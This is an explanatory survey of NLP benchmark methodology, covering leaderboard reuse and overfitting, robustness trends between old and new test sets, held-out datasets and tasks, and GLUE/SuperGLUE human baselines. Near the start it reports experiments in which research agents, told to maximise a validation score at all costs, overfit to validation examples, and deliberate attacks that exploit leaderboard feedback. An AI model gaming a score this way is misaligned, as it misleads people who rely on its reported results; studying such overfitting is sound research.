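The average inflation ranged from 0.2 to 2.8 points, depending on the model and task, and was usually smaller than the variation between repeated runs. When all eight models had this advantage, the ranking hardly changed. One pair of adjacent models swapped places on each of two tasks, and the best model stayed the same on all three. But when only one model had the advantage, it moved up the ranking in 14 of the 24 combinations of model and task. The practice is therefore fairly harmless for comparing models if everyone does it, but unfair if only some do. Random search is also a mild form of tuning, because no setting depends on the results of earlier ones.

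In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026), AI research agents running on Claude Opus used earlier validation scores to revise a training program over as many as several hundred rounds. Scores on held-out data kept pace with validation scores on all eight datasets. The proposed explanation is that good training recipes can be described briefly. A new agent given only a description of 32 tokens (words or word fragments) came within 5% of the original result or beat it in 38 of 41 cases.

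A short description leaves little room for details of particular test items. If the search could end in only M possible models, then with probability 1 − δ the test error of every one of them lies within

√(ln(2M/δ) / 2n)

of its true error, where n is the number of test items. Suppose an agent makes 50 submissions and learns only whether each beats its previous best. By its seventh improvement there are about 14 million possible histories, yet with 5,000 items the guaranteed margin is only 4.7 points, compared with 2.4 for the first submission. Agents limited to this yes-or-no feedback did as well as agents that saw full scores.

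Bertran and colleagues made the same agents overfit by giving them the validation examples and telling them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result.

Publishing a score for every task gives developers more information than a single overall score, which can make it easier to overfit to the test questions. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that when there are many criteria, the number of test items needed for reliable reuse can grow with the square root of the number of submissions rather than with its logarithm. They also attacked four multi-task benchmarks by submitting thousands of random combinations of two existing language models and using the feedback to build a final system. When the leaderboard revealed the task scores of every submission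 that no earlier one had matched or beaten on all tasks, the final system came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials. When the leaderboard revealed only new records for the overall score, this happened in 49% of trials. These attacks were deliberate, and it is still unknown how often ordinary development leads to the same problem.

### Scores that lie near a line

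A model's score on the original SQuAD test set predicts its scores on the new ones well. A straight line accounts for 99% of the variation between models on the Wikipedia set and 89% on the Amazon set. On the Amazon set, the line's slope is 1.36, so better models tend to lose fewer points. AllenNLP's version of BiDAF, an older network, fell from 77.2 to 56.2, while XLNet-123 fell from 94.9 to 85.7.

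Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found such lines across many image datasets, using more than 3,000 trained models. Percentages are awkward for this purpose because they cannot rise above 100, so the researchers first converted each accuracy with the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2, which stretches the scale near the top. The relation is then

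Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ a + b × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy).

For ImageNet and its replication, this line accounts for 99.6% of the variation. On one of the smaller image datasets, changing the model size, training time or amount of training data moved models along the line but not off it.

Most models score lower on new data, so the useful measure is how far a model's new score lies above or below the score the line predicts from its old one. Researchers call a positive difference effective robustness. For example, people and XLNet both score 95.1 on SQuAD, but people score 10.4 points higher than XLNet on Amazon reviews, which puts them far above the line.

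In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) plotted the SQuAD scores of over 350 models against their average scores on 15 other question-answering datasets. Fully fine-tuned models followed one trend regardless of architecture, and two training methods meant to improve robustness did not lift models above it. Prompted models, with or without solved examples, were well above the trend. Fine-tuning GPT-type models on more SQuAD examples, from 16 up to 1,024, moved them closer to it. However, a model above the trend does not necessarily score higher on new data. The best model given examples in its prompt did about as well on the other datasets as the best fine-tuned model, but scored more than 10 points lower on SQuAD.

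A model can also score above the line because its training data resembled the new test. In Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's experiment, BERT trained on MultiNLI scored 10 points lower on SNLI than BERT trained on SNLI, but 8.5 points higher on MultiNLI. On a plot with SNLI as the old dataset and MultiNLI as the new one, the MultiNLI-trained model would look remarkably robust, but only because it was trained on data like the new test. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) therefore proposes predicting the new score from scores on several in-distribution tests. By this measure, CLIP, an image-and-text model with a reputation for robustness, showed no robustness advantage.

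The linear relation between scores on old and new data sometimes does not hold. In *Accuracy on the Line*, models that detected tumours with 95% accuracy on tissue slides from hospitals in their training data scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% on slides from a new hospital. Similarly, in language, copies of BERT with nearly identical MultiNLI scores differ widely on HANS. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that wrong labels combined with irrelevant input features can even reverse the relation, so that models with higher scores on the old data do worse on the new.

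### Bent and V-shaped relations in BOSS

The average fall in score on BOSS, a benchmark suite for robustness in language tasks, overstates what a model would lose on a typical new dataset, because BOSS favours test datasets that are hard for models. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (2023), Yuan, Chen and colleagues chose one training dataset and three test datasets for each of five tasks. They wanted large, varied training datasets, and test datasets that came from different sources and differed from the training data in meaning. Among the test datasets that met these criteria, they preferred those on which a trained model's score fell most. For sentiment analysis, a model trained on Amazon reviews scored 90.9% on Amazon and 92.7% on IMDb film reviews, but 47.4% on DynaSent, which includes sentences written to mislead models. They included DynaSent in BOSS but left out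 IMDb.

The researchers then varied model size, training time, the amount of training data and the number of adjustable parameters, and plotted old scores against new ones.

| Shape | Where it appeared | Suggested reason |
|---|---|---|
| Straight, rising | Sentiment, finding names, most toxicity tests | What the model learns about the task carries over |
| Rising slowly, then steeply | Question answering | Models learn shortcuts first and the task itself later |
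| Falling, then rising (V-shaped) | Mainly natural language inference | Mid-strength models rely on cues such as word overlap, while stronger ones get past them |
| Falling | Toxicity, from Civil Comments to AdvCivil | The new texts come from automated attacks that break the cues |

The reasons are conjectures that Yuan and colleagues did not test separately. The V shape also needs some caution, because in their example, from MultiNLI to ANLI, the models on both arms of the V were close to guessing. Their accuracy stayed between about 28 and 38%, and guessing among three labels gives about 33%.

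Because the trends bend, a line fitted to weak models would underestimate how well stronger models transfer in question answering, and on inference tasks it would slope in the wrong direction. Many of the weak models are small or only partly trained, so a comparison limited to fully trained, competitive models could show a straight line.

### Consistency across kinds of shift

A model that performs well on one new dataset may not perform well on others. In *Investigating the Generalizability of Pretrained Language Models across Multiple Dimensions*, Dutt, Ray Choudhury and colleagues (2024) tested this for inference and reading comprehension. They combined four pretrained models, two sizes, three fine-tuning methods and three random starting points to produce 72 trained models per task. They trained the models on SNLI or SQuAD and evaluated them on 15 test sets covering new kinds of text,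 altered or misleading examples, and new combinations of familiar parts.

The rankings were similar for almost every pair of datasets. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.67 to 0.99 between pairs of inference datasets and from 0.75 to 0.93 in reading comprehension. Larger models usually did better, and full fine-tuning usually beat methods that adjust only a small part of a model. In inference, the source of a dataset mattered more to the correlation than the kind of shift. The lowest correlation was between two datasets that both test new combinations, one derived from SNLI and the other built on Wikipedia text.

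Rankings did not always hold across datasets. A fully fine-tuned large BERT scored slightly higher on SNLI than the large version of T5 trained with LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning (91.1% against 90.5%), but much lower on MultiNLI (76.6% against 87.5%). HANS rankings correlated at 0.82 with SNLI rankings, but no configuration averaged above 74% on HANS, and several stayed at 50%. Altered and misleading examples caused the largest relative losses in both tasks.

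The 72 models also differed greatly in overall quality, with average SNLI scores from 78 to 93%. Strong models tend to beat weak ones on any test, which alone could produce high correlations. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, removed this effect. They fine-tuned two families of open language models, OPT and OLMo2, on small samples of SNLI or MultiNLI and tested them on seven other datasets at many points during training. For each dataset d they predicted the new score from the in-distribution score and kept the remainder:

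e_d = s_d − f_d(s_in).

They then correlated the differences between actual and predicted scores across datasets, to test whether a model that did better than predicted on one dataset also did so on another. They found no general pattern, and the same two datasets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another. OPT with 30 billion parameters, trained on SNLI, scored 86.0% on MultiNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, a test of sentence pairs with very similar wording on which guessing would score 50%.

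The two results are compatible because Dutt and colleagues compared different finished models, while Boglioni and colleagues compared stages in the training of the same model. Scores on one shifted dataset can help choose between a weak and a strong model, but they are poor evidence that a model has general robustness beyond what its ordinary score implies. However, the second study's small training samples made its scores unstable, and this noise could hide a weak pattern.

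### The relation in general language models

For general language models, which lack an in-distribution score for the task, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used loss instead, which measures how little probability a model gives to the correct text. They compared the loss on general web text with the loss on the correct answers of tests such as MMLU, a collection of exam questions, for more than 6,000 saved stages of training. The points followed curves of the form

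L_y ≈ K (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y,

where L_x and L_y are the two losses, E_x and E_y are the lowest values the losses can reach, and K and κ are fitted numbers.

Changing the pretraining data moved models to a clearly different curve. Changing the architecture or tokenizer made little difference, and changing the model's size made almost none. Similarly, in image recognition, most changes to a model only move it along the line. But a smooth loss curve does not ensure a useful score. One model followed the curve on a set of science questions without ever answering them better than chance.

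Predicting the scores themselves is less reliable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data on how task performance changes with pretraining loss and found a close fit to a linear trend in only 39% of cases. They also found that apparently harmless changes to the experiment could change the trend completely. Outsiders who do not know a commercial model's pretraining data also cannot tell which curve the model should follow, or whether a good result on a new dataset lies above that curve.

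## Holding out whole datasets and whole tasks

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers trained a model on one dataset and tested it on others. They can also train a model on several datasets together and test it on datasets that were not in the mixture. This is a much harder test than randomly splitting the pooled examples, which would put every dataset in both the training and test data. The test questions would then share their source text, their writers' habits and their labelling rules with the training questions. Testing on several held-out datasets also shows how much the result depends on the choice of test dataset.

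### The MRQA 2019 shared task

A shared task is an open competition in which teams work on the same problem with the same data. For the *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019), the organisers converted 18 English question-answering datasets to one format. Six, including SQuAD, were for training. For another six, teams received development examples, which they could use to check their systems but not to train them. The last six were hidden, and teams did not know which datasets they were. The final score was the unweighted average F1 over the 12 held-out test sets, most of which had about 1,500 questions.

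Ten teams took part. The table shows two of their systems and the organisers' stronger baseline, a BERT-Large model trained on a mixture of the six training datasets. The first column gives scores on development questions for the training datasets, so it measures in-distribution performance.

| System | Training datasets | Partly visible | Hidden | All 12 held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Net (Baidu) | 84.1 | 68.9 | 76.1 | 72.5 |
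| Delphi (Apple) | 82.3 | 66.9 | 74.6 | 70.8 |
| BERT-Large baseline | 76.3 | 57.4 | 66.1 | 61.8 |

The winner, D-Net, beat the baseline by 10.7 points. Every system, including both baselines, scored higher on the hidden datasets than on the partly visible ones because the hidden datasets were easier. Comparing D-Net with the baseline on each group is therefore a fairer way to check whether the development examples helped. D-Net led by 11.5 points on the partly visible datasets and 10.0 on the hidden ones, but the baseline also had more room for improvement on the partly visible datasets. D-Net closed 27% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score on the partly visible datasets, and 29% on the hidden ones. These results show no sign that the teams tuned their systems to the datasets they could see.

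The systems ranked in nearly the same order on the held-out datasets as on the training datasets, but their scores were much lower on the held-out ones. D-Net scored 11.6 points lower there, though part of that drop may come from a difference in difficulty between the two groups of datasets.

The organisers tested how much a little data from the target dataset would help by fine-tuning BERT-Large further on the development examples of each partly visible dataset. This raised its average by 4.6 points, but it caught up with D-Net on only one of the six datasets, whose questions came from templates covering a limited number of relations. D-Net's advantage therefore came mostly from using a stronger model. The top three systems all used XLNet, a newer pretrained network than BERT. One team instead used a method meant specifically to improve generalisation, training its model to discard information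 about which dataset a question came from. This added 1.9 points to BERT-Base but only 0.4 to BERT-Large.

### What the single answer format removed

Every answer in MRQA had to be an unbroken stretch of the passage. The organisers chose this format because it is easy to score and many datasets already used it. It excluded questions without an answer, follow-up questions in a conversation, and finding the right passage. Four of the held-out datasets had been multiple-choice, so the organisers removed the answer options and kept only questions whose correct answer appeared in the passage. They also cut passages to 800 tokens.

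The change matters most for DROP, a dataset about quantities in Wikipedia passages, because many of its answers are numbers that the reader has to calculate. In *MultiQA*, an earlier study whose method the MRQA baseline follows, Talmor and Berant (2019) found a usable stretch of text for 33,573 of DROP's roughly 96,000 questions. They still tested on the complete development set, where a BERT-Base model trained on five other datasets matched the correct answer exactly for 11.3% of questions. The BERT-Base baseline in MRQA, trained on a similar mixture, scored 28.3% on the DROP questions that remained. Most of the difference probably comes from the missing questions.

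MRQA therefore tests transfer to new text and new styles of question, but not to new kinds of answer. The conversion may also have made some questions unfairly hard, because a question can have several reasonable answers once its answer options are removed. The organisers tried to control for this by checking random examples by hand.

### What training on more datasets gains

A mixture of datasets usually contains more examples than any one of them, so a fair comparison should keep the total number of examples fixed. Talmor and Berant trained models on 75,000 examples from a single dataset or 15,000 from each of five. The table shows the percentage of answers their BERT model got exactly right on five datasets outside the mixture.

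| Training data | CQ (web searches) | CWQ (multi-step) | ComQA (user questions) | WikiHop (artificial) | DROP (quantities) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 23.6 | 12.0 | 20.0 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| TriviaQA with web text | 35.4 | 19.7 | 28.6 | 6.3 | 3.6 |
| HotpotQA | 27.7 | 15.5 | 22.1 | 10.2 | 9.1 |
| Mixture of five | 34.0 | 18.2 | 30.9 | 11.7 | 8.6 |
| The test dataset's own training set | 30.8 | 27.1 | 51.6 | 52.9 | 17.9 |

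The best single source depends on the test dataset. TriviaQA is a good source for questions about web text but the worst one for DROP. The mixture is rarely the best but always close to it, scoring on average 3.7% below the best single source. Developers who use the mixture do not have to know in advance which source will suit the new data.

On every dataset in the table except CQ, which has only about 1,300 training examples, both approaches scored well below a model trained on that dataset. Even with the best source for each test dataset, scores were on average 31.5% lower than with training on the test dataset itself (a target drop, as a percentage of the baseline). The loss was largest on WikiHop, whose questions are database entries rather than sentences. Further training on a limited number of WikiHop examples raised the score from at most 12.6 to about 50, so the unfamiliar form of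 the questions explains most of the failure.

Adding more examples from the same five datasets helped less than the average suggests. Talmor and Berant report an average improvement of 26% from increasing the total from 37,000 to 375,000 examples. But the score on DROP rose by 79%, from 6.3 to 11.3, while scores on the other four rose by only 8 to 17%.

Later models also benefit from varied training data. Luo, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Choose Your QA Model Wisely*, trained nine models on the MRQA data. Training on all six datasets raised average F1 on six held-out datasets by 1.9 to 7.0 points over the best single training dataset for each test. On the training datasets' own tests, eight of the nine models changed by about a point or less, so an in-distribution test would not have shown most of the benefit. But the combined training set was also several times larger, so the gain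 cannot be attributed to variety alone.

### Holding out whole tasks

All the MRQA datasets belong to one task, finding an answer in a passage, but in 2021 three groups held out entire tasks. They used instruction tuning: they rewrote examples from many datasets as plain-language instructions with answers and fine-tuned a model on them. They then tested the model on instructions for a kind of task that was not in the training data.

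Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, sorted 62 datasets into 12 groups by task to train FLAN, a model with 137 billion parameters. They counted a dataset as unseen only if no dataset from its group had been in training, so they trained a separate copy of the model for each group they tested, leaving that group out. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, also used 62 datasets in 12 groups. They trained a single model, T0, with 11 billion parameters, and held out four tasks at once: inference, sentence completion, working out what a pronoun refers to (coreference), and telling apart the senses of a word.

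Both groups worried about near relatives of the held-out tasks, but they disagreed about which tasks these were.

| When testing inference | FLAN | T0 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases | Excluded from training | Kept |
| Choosing the most plausible continuation of a text | Kept | Excluded from training |

Sanh and colleagues kept paraphrase tasks in training for two reasons. A paraphrase requires each sentence to entail the other, whereas inference requires entailment in only one direction. Earlier work had also found that training on a paraphrase dataset before an inference dataset worsened the inference results. Sanh and colleagues excluded sentence completion because choosing a plausible continuation can be a kind of inference. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that assigning tasks to groups is partly subjective.

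Training data can also include datasets related to a held-out task if they are classified under a different task. T0 was trained on Quoref, a question-answering dataset designed to require coreference resolution, although coreference was one of the held-out tasks. Sanh and colleagues grouped datasets mainly by format, and considered it impractical to search every question-answering dataset for questions that require coreference resolution.

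### What instruction tuning gained

The most direct baseline for T0 is the same network without instruction tuning. The scores below are medians over several wordings of the instructions.

| Held-out dataset | Guessing | Untuned network | T0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (inference, two labels) | 50 | 51.8 | 81.2 |
| ANLI, first part (inference, three labels) | 33 | 32.9 | 44.7 |
| StoryCloze (story endings) | 50 | 48.9 | 94.7 |
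| HellaSwag (continuations) | 25 | 27.7 | 33.7 |
| WiC (word senses) | 50 | 50.2 | 57.2 |

T0 outperformed the untuned network on all 11 held-out datasets. It matched or beat GPT-3, a general model about 16 times its size, on nine of them. But the improvement varied widely, and T0 still scored close to chance on WiC and HellaSwag.

The HellaSwag result partly reflects the wording of the prompt. When Sanh and colleagues removed the instructions and had the model continue the text, its score rose from 33.7 to 57.9. A version of T0 with HellaSwag in its training data scored 85.8. A low score on a held-out task can therefore come from a failure to interpret the prompt rather than an inability to do the task.

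FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model was given solved examples, but it was much weaker than models trained for each task. On MultiNLI and SNLI, the inference datasets from earlier sections, FLAN averaged 51.1% and 43.0%, while the best fine-tuned models of the time scored about 92% and 91%. Instruction tuning improved the underlying model on only three of seven tasks that amount to finishing a sentence.

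Wei and colleagues also found that performance on three held-out groups rose as they added more groups to training, although adding sentiment analysis made almost no difference. They added the groups in a fixed order, so the experiment does not show which ones helped most. Training on the same examples without instructions lowered the average on four held-out groups to 37.3, compared with 55.2 for FLAN.

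Instruction tuning made FLAN models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse on held-out tasks, but it helped a T0 model with only 3 billion. Sanh and colleagues suggest that T0's different pretraining or more varied prompts could explain the difference.

### How the result depends on the grouping

Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, measured how much the choice of held-out tasks matters. They built the Natural Instructions dataset by breaking the guidelines that dataset makers had given to online workers into 61 small tasks, such as writing a question or a wrong answer. They sorted the tasks into six categories and trained BART, a network with 140 million parameters, under four different splits. The scores of GPT-3, which they did not train, indicate how hard each test set was. All scores are ROUGE-L, which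 measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the output in the same order.

| What they held out | BART | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Two random tasks from each category | 32 | 24 |
| Every question-writing task | 17 | 33 |
| Every task from one source dataset, QASC | 51 | 22 |
| Only QASC's question-writing task | 56 | 33 |

The same method scores from 17 to 56, depending on the split, on tasks that all count as unseen. BART did worst when the whole question-writing category was left out of training, even though GPT-3 scored higher on those tasks than on the randomly selected ones.

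Mishra and colleagues report results by category. BART scored 46 on held-out question-writing tasks under the random split, when it had trained on other tasks of that kind, and 17 when the entire category was held out. The number of training tasks was almost the same (49 and 48), and GPT-3 scored 33 on question writing both times. So most of BART's ability to write questions for a new task came from other question-writing tasks. The two test sets do not contain exactly the same tasks, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of 29 points.

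### When training covers most known tasks

The training collections soon became much larger. Super-NaturalInstructions, released in 2022, has more than 1,600 tasks. According to *Differentiable Instruction Optimization for Cross-Task Generalization* (2023), its English part has 119 test tasks of 12 types, which leaves 757 tasks of 60 other types for training.

Each addition to the training data leaves fewer familiar tasks to hold out. This already happened with T0. A version called T0++ was also trained on GPT-3's evaluation datasets and most of SuperGLUE, which left only natural language inference and BIG-bench tasks held out. The extra training tasks did not help everywhere. T0++ did better than T0 on 10 of 14 BIG-bench tasks, but on one logic task it scored 43.6 to T0's 55.4.

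Developers of general models now often keep test questions, rather than whole tasks, out of the training data. *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets* (2025) notes that many public instruction collections include questions from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, two common tests of chat models. The researchers used a language model to find training instructions that overlapped in meaning with test questions, and removed them, which left about 1.47 million new examples. This makes it less likely that a model has memorised the answers, but other examples of the same tasks can stay in the training data. A good score therefore shows generalisation to new questions, not to new tasks.

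With most commercial models, outsiders cannot make even this check, because the training data is secret. The original test is still possible for researchers who control a model's training, or who can write a task unlike anything that existed when the model was trained. (A related design holds out one benchmark and predicts each model's score on it from its other scores. This tests how informative the scores are, not whether a model can do something new.)

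Controlled experiments suggest that the spread of the training tasks matters as well as their number. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), each task is an artificial linear problem that corresponds to a direction on a sphere. The training tasks came from a cap around one pole and the test tasks from the opposite side. The models began to solve the test tasks once the training cap reached about 120° from its centre, regardless of the number of dimensions. The similarity of two such tasks is easy to calculate as the inner product of their directions, w₁ᵀw₂. Language tasks have no such obvious measure, so it is hard to say how far a held-out task is from the training data.

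### Choosing what to hold out and what to report

Anyone running such a test has to decide how closely the training and test material may be related. A simple check is to compare their wording. *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?* (2026) compared each of 110 test questions with 174 training questions and with the subtitles of the training videos. No pair reached a similarity of 0.8 on any of four measures. This rules out near copies, but two questions can test the same skill without sharing any words.

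Another option is to measure how well training on one dataset prepares a model for another. Talmor and Berant used

F = P₁₂/P₂ + P₂₁/P₁,

where P₁₂ is the score after training on dataset 1 and testing on dataset 2, P₂₁ is the reverse, and P₁ and P₂ are the in-distribution scores. If transfer were perfect in both directions, F would be 2. From their BERT results, F is 1.63 for TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both pair trivia questions with web text, and 0.46 for SQuAD and SearchQA. A tester could treat pairs above some limit as relatives and keep them on the same side of the split. The limit should be fixed in advance, because excluding every dataset that helps would guarantee a poor result.

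Given how much the grouping changed BART's scores, it is safer to run both a loose and a strict split. The difference in scores between them shows how much the model depends on training data closely related to the test data.

The number of held-out datasets affects how precisely the average score estimates performance on new data. If the datasets were a random sample, the standard error of the average would be s/√k, where s is the standard deviation of the scores and k is the number of datasets. D-Net's 12 scores have a standard deviation of about 10.6 points, which gives a standard error of 3.1, or 4.3 with six datasets. The 7-point difference between its results on the hidden and partly visible datasets could therefore easily be due to which datasets happened to be in each group.

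Comparing two systems on the same datasets is more precise, because both are tested on the same easy and hard ones. D-Net's average lead over Delphi was 1.7 points, with a standard error of about 0.5. Twelve datasets were enough to rank these two systems, but not to predict either one's score on a new dataset.

When whole tasks are held out, the number of tasks matters more than the number of datasets. Five of T0's 11 test datasets are for natural language inference, so that one task would make up nearly half of a plain average. Averaging within each task first gives every task equal weight. Holding out more tasks leaves fewer for training, unless researchers train a new model for each held-out group, as Wei and colleagues did.

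An average can also hide a serious weakness. D-Net's F1 ranged from 89.0 on the template questions to 53.5 on RACE, a set of English exams for Chinese students. D-Net would have come third if systems were ranked by their worst score, behind Delphi with 53.9 and another XLNet system with 53.8. These differences are too small to mean much on 1,502 questions, and the worst score tends to fall as testers add datasets. RACE is also one of the datasets used without its answer options, so some of its questions may no longer have a single correct answer. The worst score is most useful when compared with a human baseline or the score of a model trained on that dataset, because either comparison would help show whether the system or the dataset is at fault.

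## Choosing tasks and measuring people on them: GLUE and SuperGLUE

When researchers choose their own test tasks, the choice can change the result, as it did for BART in the previous section. A published suite gives every team the same tasks, which makes their scores easier to compare, but any fault in the selection affects every team's scores. GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) and its successor SuperGLUE are the best-known suites for fine-tuned models. Both include an estimate of how well people do on the same tasks.

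### GLUE's nine tasks

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) built *GLUE* entirely from existing datasets, reasoning that researchers already considered them challenging and interesting. All nine datasets consist of English sentences or sentence pairs. Some of the training sets are very small, so a model trained on them from scratch should do badly, and pretraining or training on other tasks should help.

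| Task | What the system decides | Training examples | BERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 8,500 | 60.5 | 66.4 |
| SST-2 | Whether a sentence from a film review is positive | 67,000 | 94.9 | 97.8 |
| MRPC | Whether two news sentences mean the same | 3,700 | 87.4 | 83.6 |
| STS-B | How similar two sentences are, from 1 to 5 | 7,000 | 87.1 | 92.7 |
| QQP | Whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same | 364,000 | 80.7 | 70.0 |
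| MultiNLI | Inference, three labels | 393,000 | 86.3 | 92.4 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | 105,000 | 92.7 | 91.2 |
| RTE | Inference, two labels | 2,500 | 70.1 | 93.6 |
| WNLI | Whether a pronoun refers to a given noun | 634 | 65.1 | 95.9 |
| Average | | | 80.5 | 87.1 |

The scores in the last two columns come from a later study, described below. Most are accuracies. Where a task has two metrics, the table shows their average. CoLA uses the Matthews correlation, multiplied here by 100. Uninformed guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100, so a score of 66.4 does not mean that people misjudged a third of the sentences.

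QNLI and WNLI are older tasks converted into sentence pairs, and both conversions caused problems. The first release of QNLI contained an artifact that made it easier than intended, and GLUE's creators had to replace it. In WNLI, some sentences appear in both the training and development sets with opposite labels, so a model that memorises the training set does worse than chance on the development set. BERT scored 65.1 on the WNLI test set, the same as always giving the more common answer, and by May 2019 no system on the leaderboard had done better. People scored 95.9, which shows that the task was not broken, although several research papers had suggested it was.

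For four of GLUE's nine datasets (CoLA, QQP, MultiNLI and WNLI), the test labels had never been public. Developers ran their systems on the test sentences and uploaded the answers to a website, which returned a score for each task and ranked systems by their average score. Developers therefore couldn't train on the secret labels, although they could still tune their systems to the scores.

GLUE also has a diagnostic set, which does not count towards the average. The researchers took sentences from news, Reddit, Wikipedia and academic papers and edited each one slightly to make a pair that tests a particular feature of language, such as double negation. For example, "I have never seen a hummingbird" entails "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", but not the reverse. Labelling every pair in both directions gave 1,100 examples. Hypothesis-only classifiers trained on SNLI and MultiNLI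 scored 32.7% and 36.4% on these examples, close to chance, so the cues from those datasets don't help on the diagnostic set.

Six NLP researchers labelled 100 of the diagnostic examples and averaged 0.80 on a three-label version of the Matthews correlation. In mid-2019, the best systems were overtaking people on the main average but still scored only 0.42 on the diagnostic set. The set deliberately includes a disproportionate number of difficult constructions, so its makers recommend it for analysing errors and comparing models, not for estimating how well a system will perform in use.

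### Measuring people on GLUE

In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) used the same procedure to estimate human performance on all nine GLUE tasks. Online workers read short instructions and practised on 20 examples whose answers they could check. Those who got at least 65% right could continue. Five workers then labelled each of 500 random test items per task (145 for WNLI), and the majority label counted as the human answer. Pay averaged $17 an hour for labelling and $7.60 an hour for training.

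Nangia and Bowman call the resulting 87.1 a conservative estimate, and there is good evidence that people can do better. On CoLA the workers scored 66.4, while five linguistics PhD students scored 71.3 in an earlier study. On QQP the workers scored more than ten points below BERT, but Nangia and Bowman had found it hard to write instructions that matched the dataset's labels, while BERT could infer how the labels were applied from 364,000 examples. When they retrained BERT on only 1,000 of these examples, it scored below the workers.

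Nangia and Bowman also rescored people and BERT on only the items where all five workers had agreed. People's average rose to 93.7 and BERT's to 83.5, which widened the gap from 6.6 to 10.2 points. They suggest that unclear guidelines had held the workers back. This is plausible, but keeping only the items on which people agree also favours people, so the gap would have widened somewhat even if the guidelines had been clear.

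Microsoft (2019) announced that its MT-DNN system had reached 87.6 on 6 June 2019, passing the human estimate. The gain came mainly from a new method for WNLI, which raised the system's score on that task from 65.1 to 89.0 and added 2.7 points to the nine-task average. Without that improvement, the system would have stayed below the human estimate. It was still almost seven points behind people on WNLI itself.

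### How SuperGLUE's makers chose its tasks

With so little room left on GLUE, Wang and colleagues asked NLP researchers to propose harder tasks for SuperGLUE. They set six criteria:

- Substance: the task tests understanding of, and reasoning about, English texts.
- Difficulty: current systems cannot do it, but most college-educated English speakers can, without specialist knowledge.
- Evaluability: an automatic score exists that agrees well with human judgement, which rules out some tasks that involve writing text.
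- Public data: training data already exists, preferably with a test set whose labels can be kept private.
- Format: inputs and outputs are fairly simple, so that developers don't build a special architecture for one task.
- Licence: researchers may use and redistribute the data.

The researchers received about 30 task proposals. They turned some down because of licences or complicated formats, and tested the rest on BERT and on online workers. They then dropped tasks that people could not do without long training and tasks on which BERT scored too close to human performance. The paper gives scores for several of the rejected tasks.

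| Rejected task | Metric | BERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-Wiki (paraphrases with similar wording) | Accuracy | 91.9 | 84 |
| Quora Insincere Questions | F1 | 67.2 | 66.7 |
| GAP (pronouns) | F1 | 91.0 | 94.9 |
| Ultra-Fine Entity Typing, simplified | F1 | 55.0 | 60.2 |
| Query Well-Formedness | Accuracy | 82.3 | 88.4 |

Wang and colleagues did not publish a minimum gap between human and BERT scores for accepting a task. The largest gap among these rejected tasks is 6.1 points, and the smallest among the accepted ones, measured against the same kind of BERT model, is 10.5. A small gap can also come from weak human scores. Wang and colleagues note that their human results depended on how clear the instructions were and how hard the workers tried, so a task like Quora Insincere Questions may have been rejected because its instructions were poor.

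All six criteria apply to individual tasks, and none requires the tasks together to cover the main parts of language understanding. The suite's coverage therefore depends on which tasks people happened to propose and which proposals passed the filter. This supports the criticism in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) that the suite's makers present success on these particular tasks as progress towards understanding language in general.

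### The eight tasks and the launch results

SuperGLUE kept two GLUE tasks, RTE and the pronoun task WNLI, and added six others. The pronoun task, now called WSC, no longer had the repeated sentences that had made WNLI's development set misleading.

In COPA, the system is given the sentence "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and has to pick the more likely cause, "The sun was rising" or "The grass was cut". In WiC, it has to tell whether a word has the same sense in two contexts, such as "Room and board" and "He nailed boards across the windows". MultiRC uses longer texts, such as a story in which Susan invites five friends to her party. At first one is too sick to come, but on the day all five turn up. The system is given several answers to the question "Did Susan's sick friend recover?" and has to label each one separately as true or false.

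The table gives the scores that Wang and colleagues reported at launch for their best BERT system and for people. Where a task has two metrics, the score is again their average. The gaps are differences between unrounded scores.

| Task | What the system decides | Training examples | Best BERT | People | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | The answer to a yes-or-no question about a passage | 9,427 | 79.0 | 89.0 | 10.0 |
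| CB | Whether a speaker is committed to the truth of a clause | 250 | 87.6 | 97.4 | 9.8 |
| COPA | The more plausible cause or effect | 400 | 73.8 | 100.0 | 26.2 |
| MultiRC | Which of the listed answers are true | 5,100 | 47.1 | 66.9 | 19.8 |
| ReCoRD | Which name fills a gap in a statement about a news story | 101,000 | 71.7 | 91.5 | 19.9 |
| RTE | Inference, two labels | 2,500 | 79.0 | 93.6 | 14.6 |
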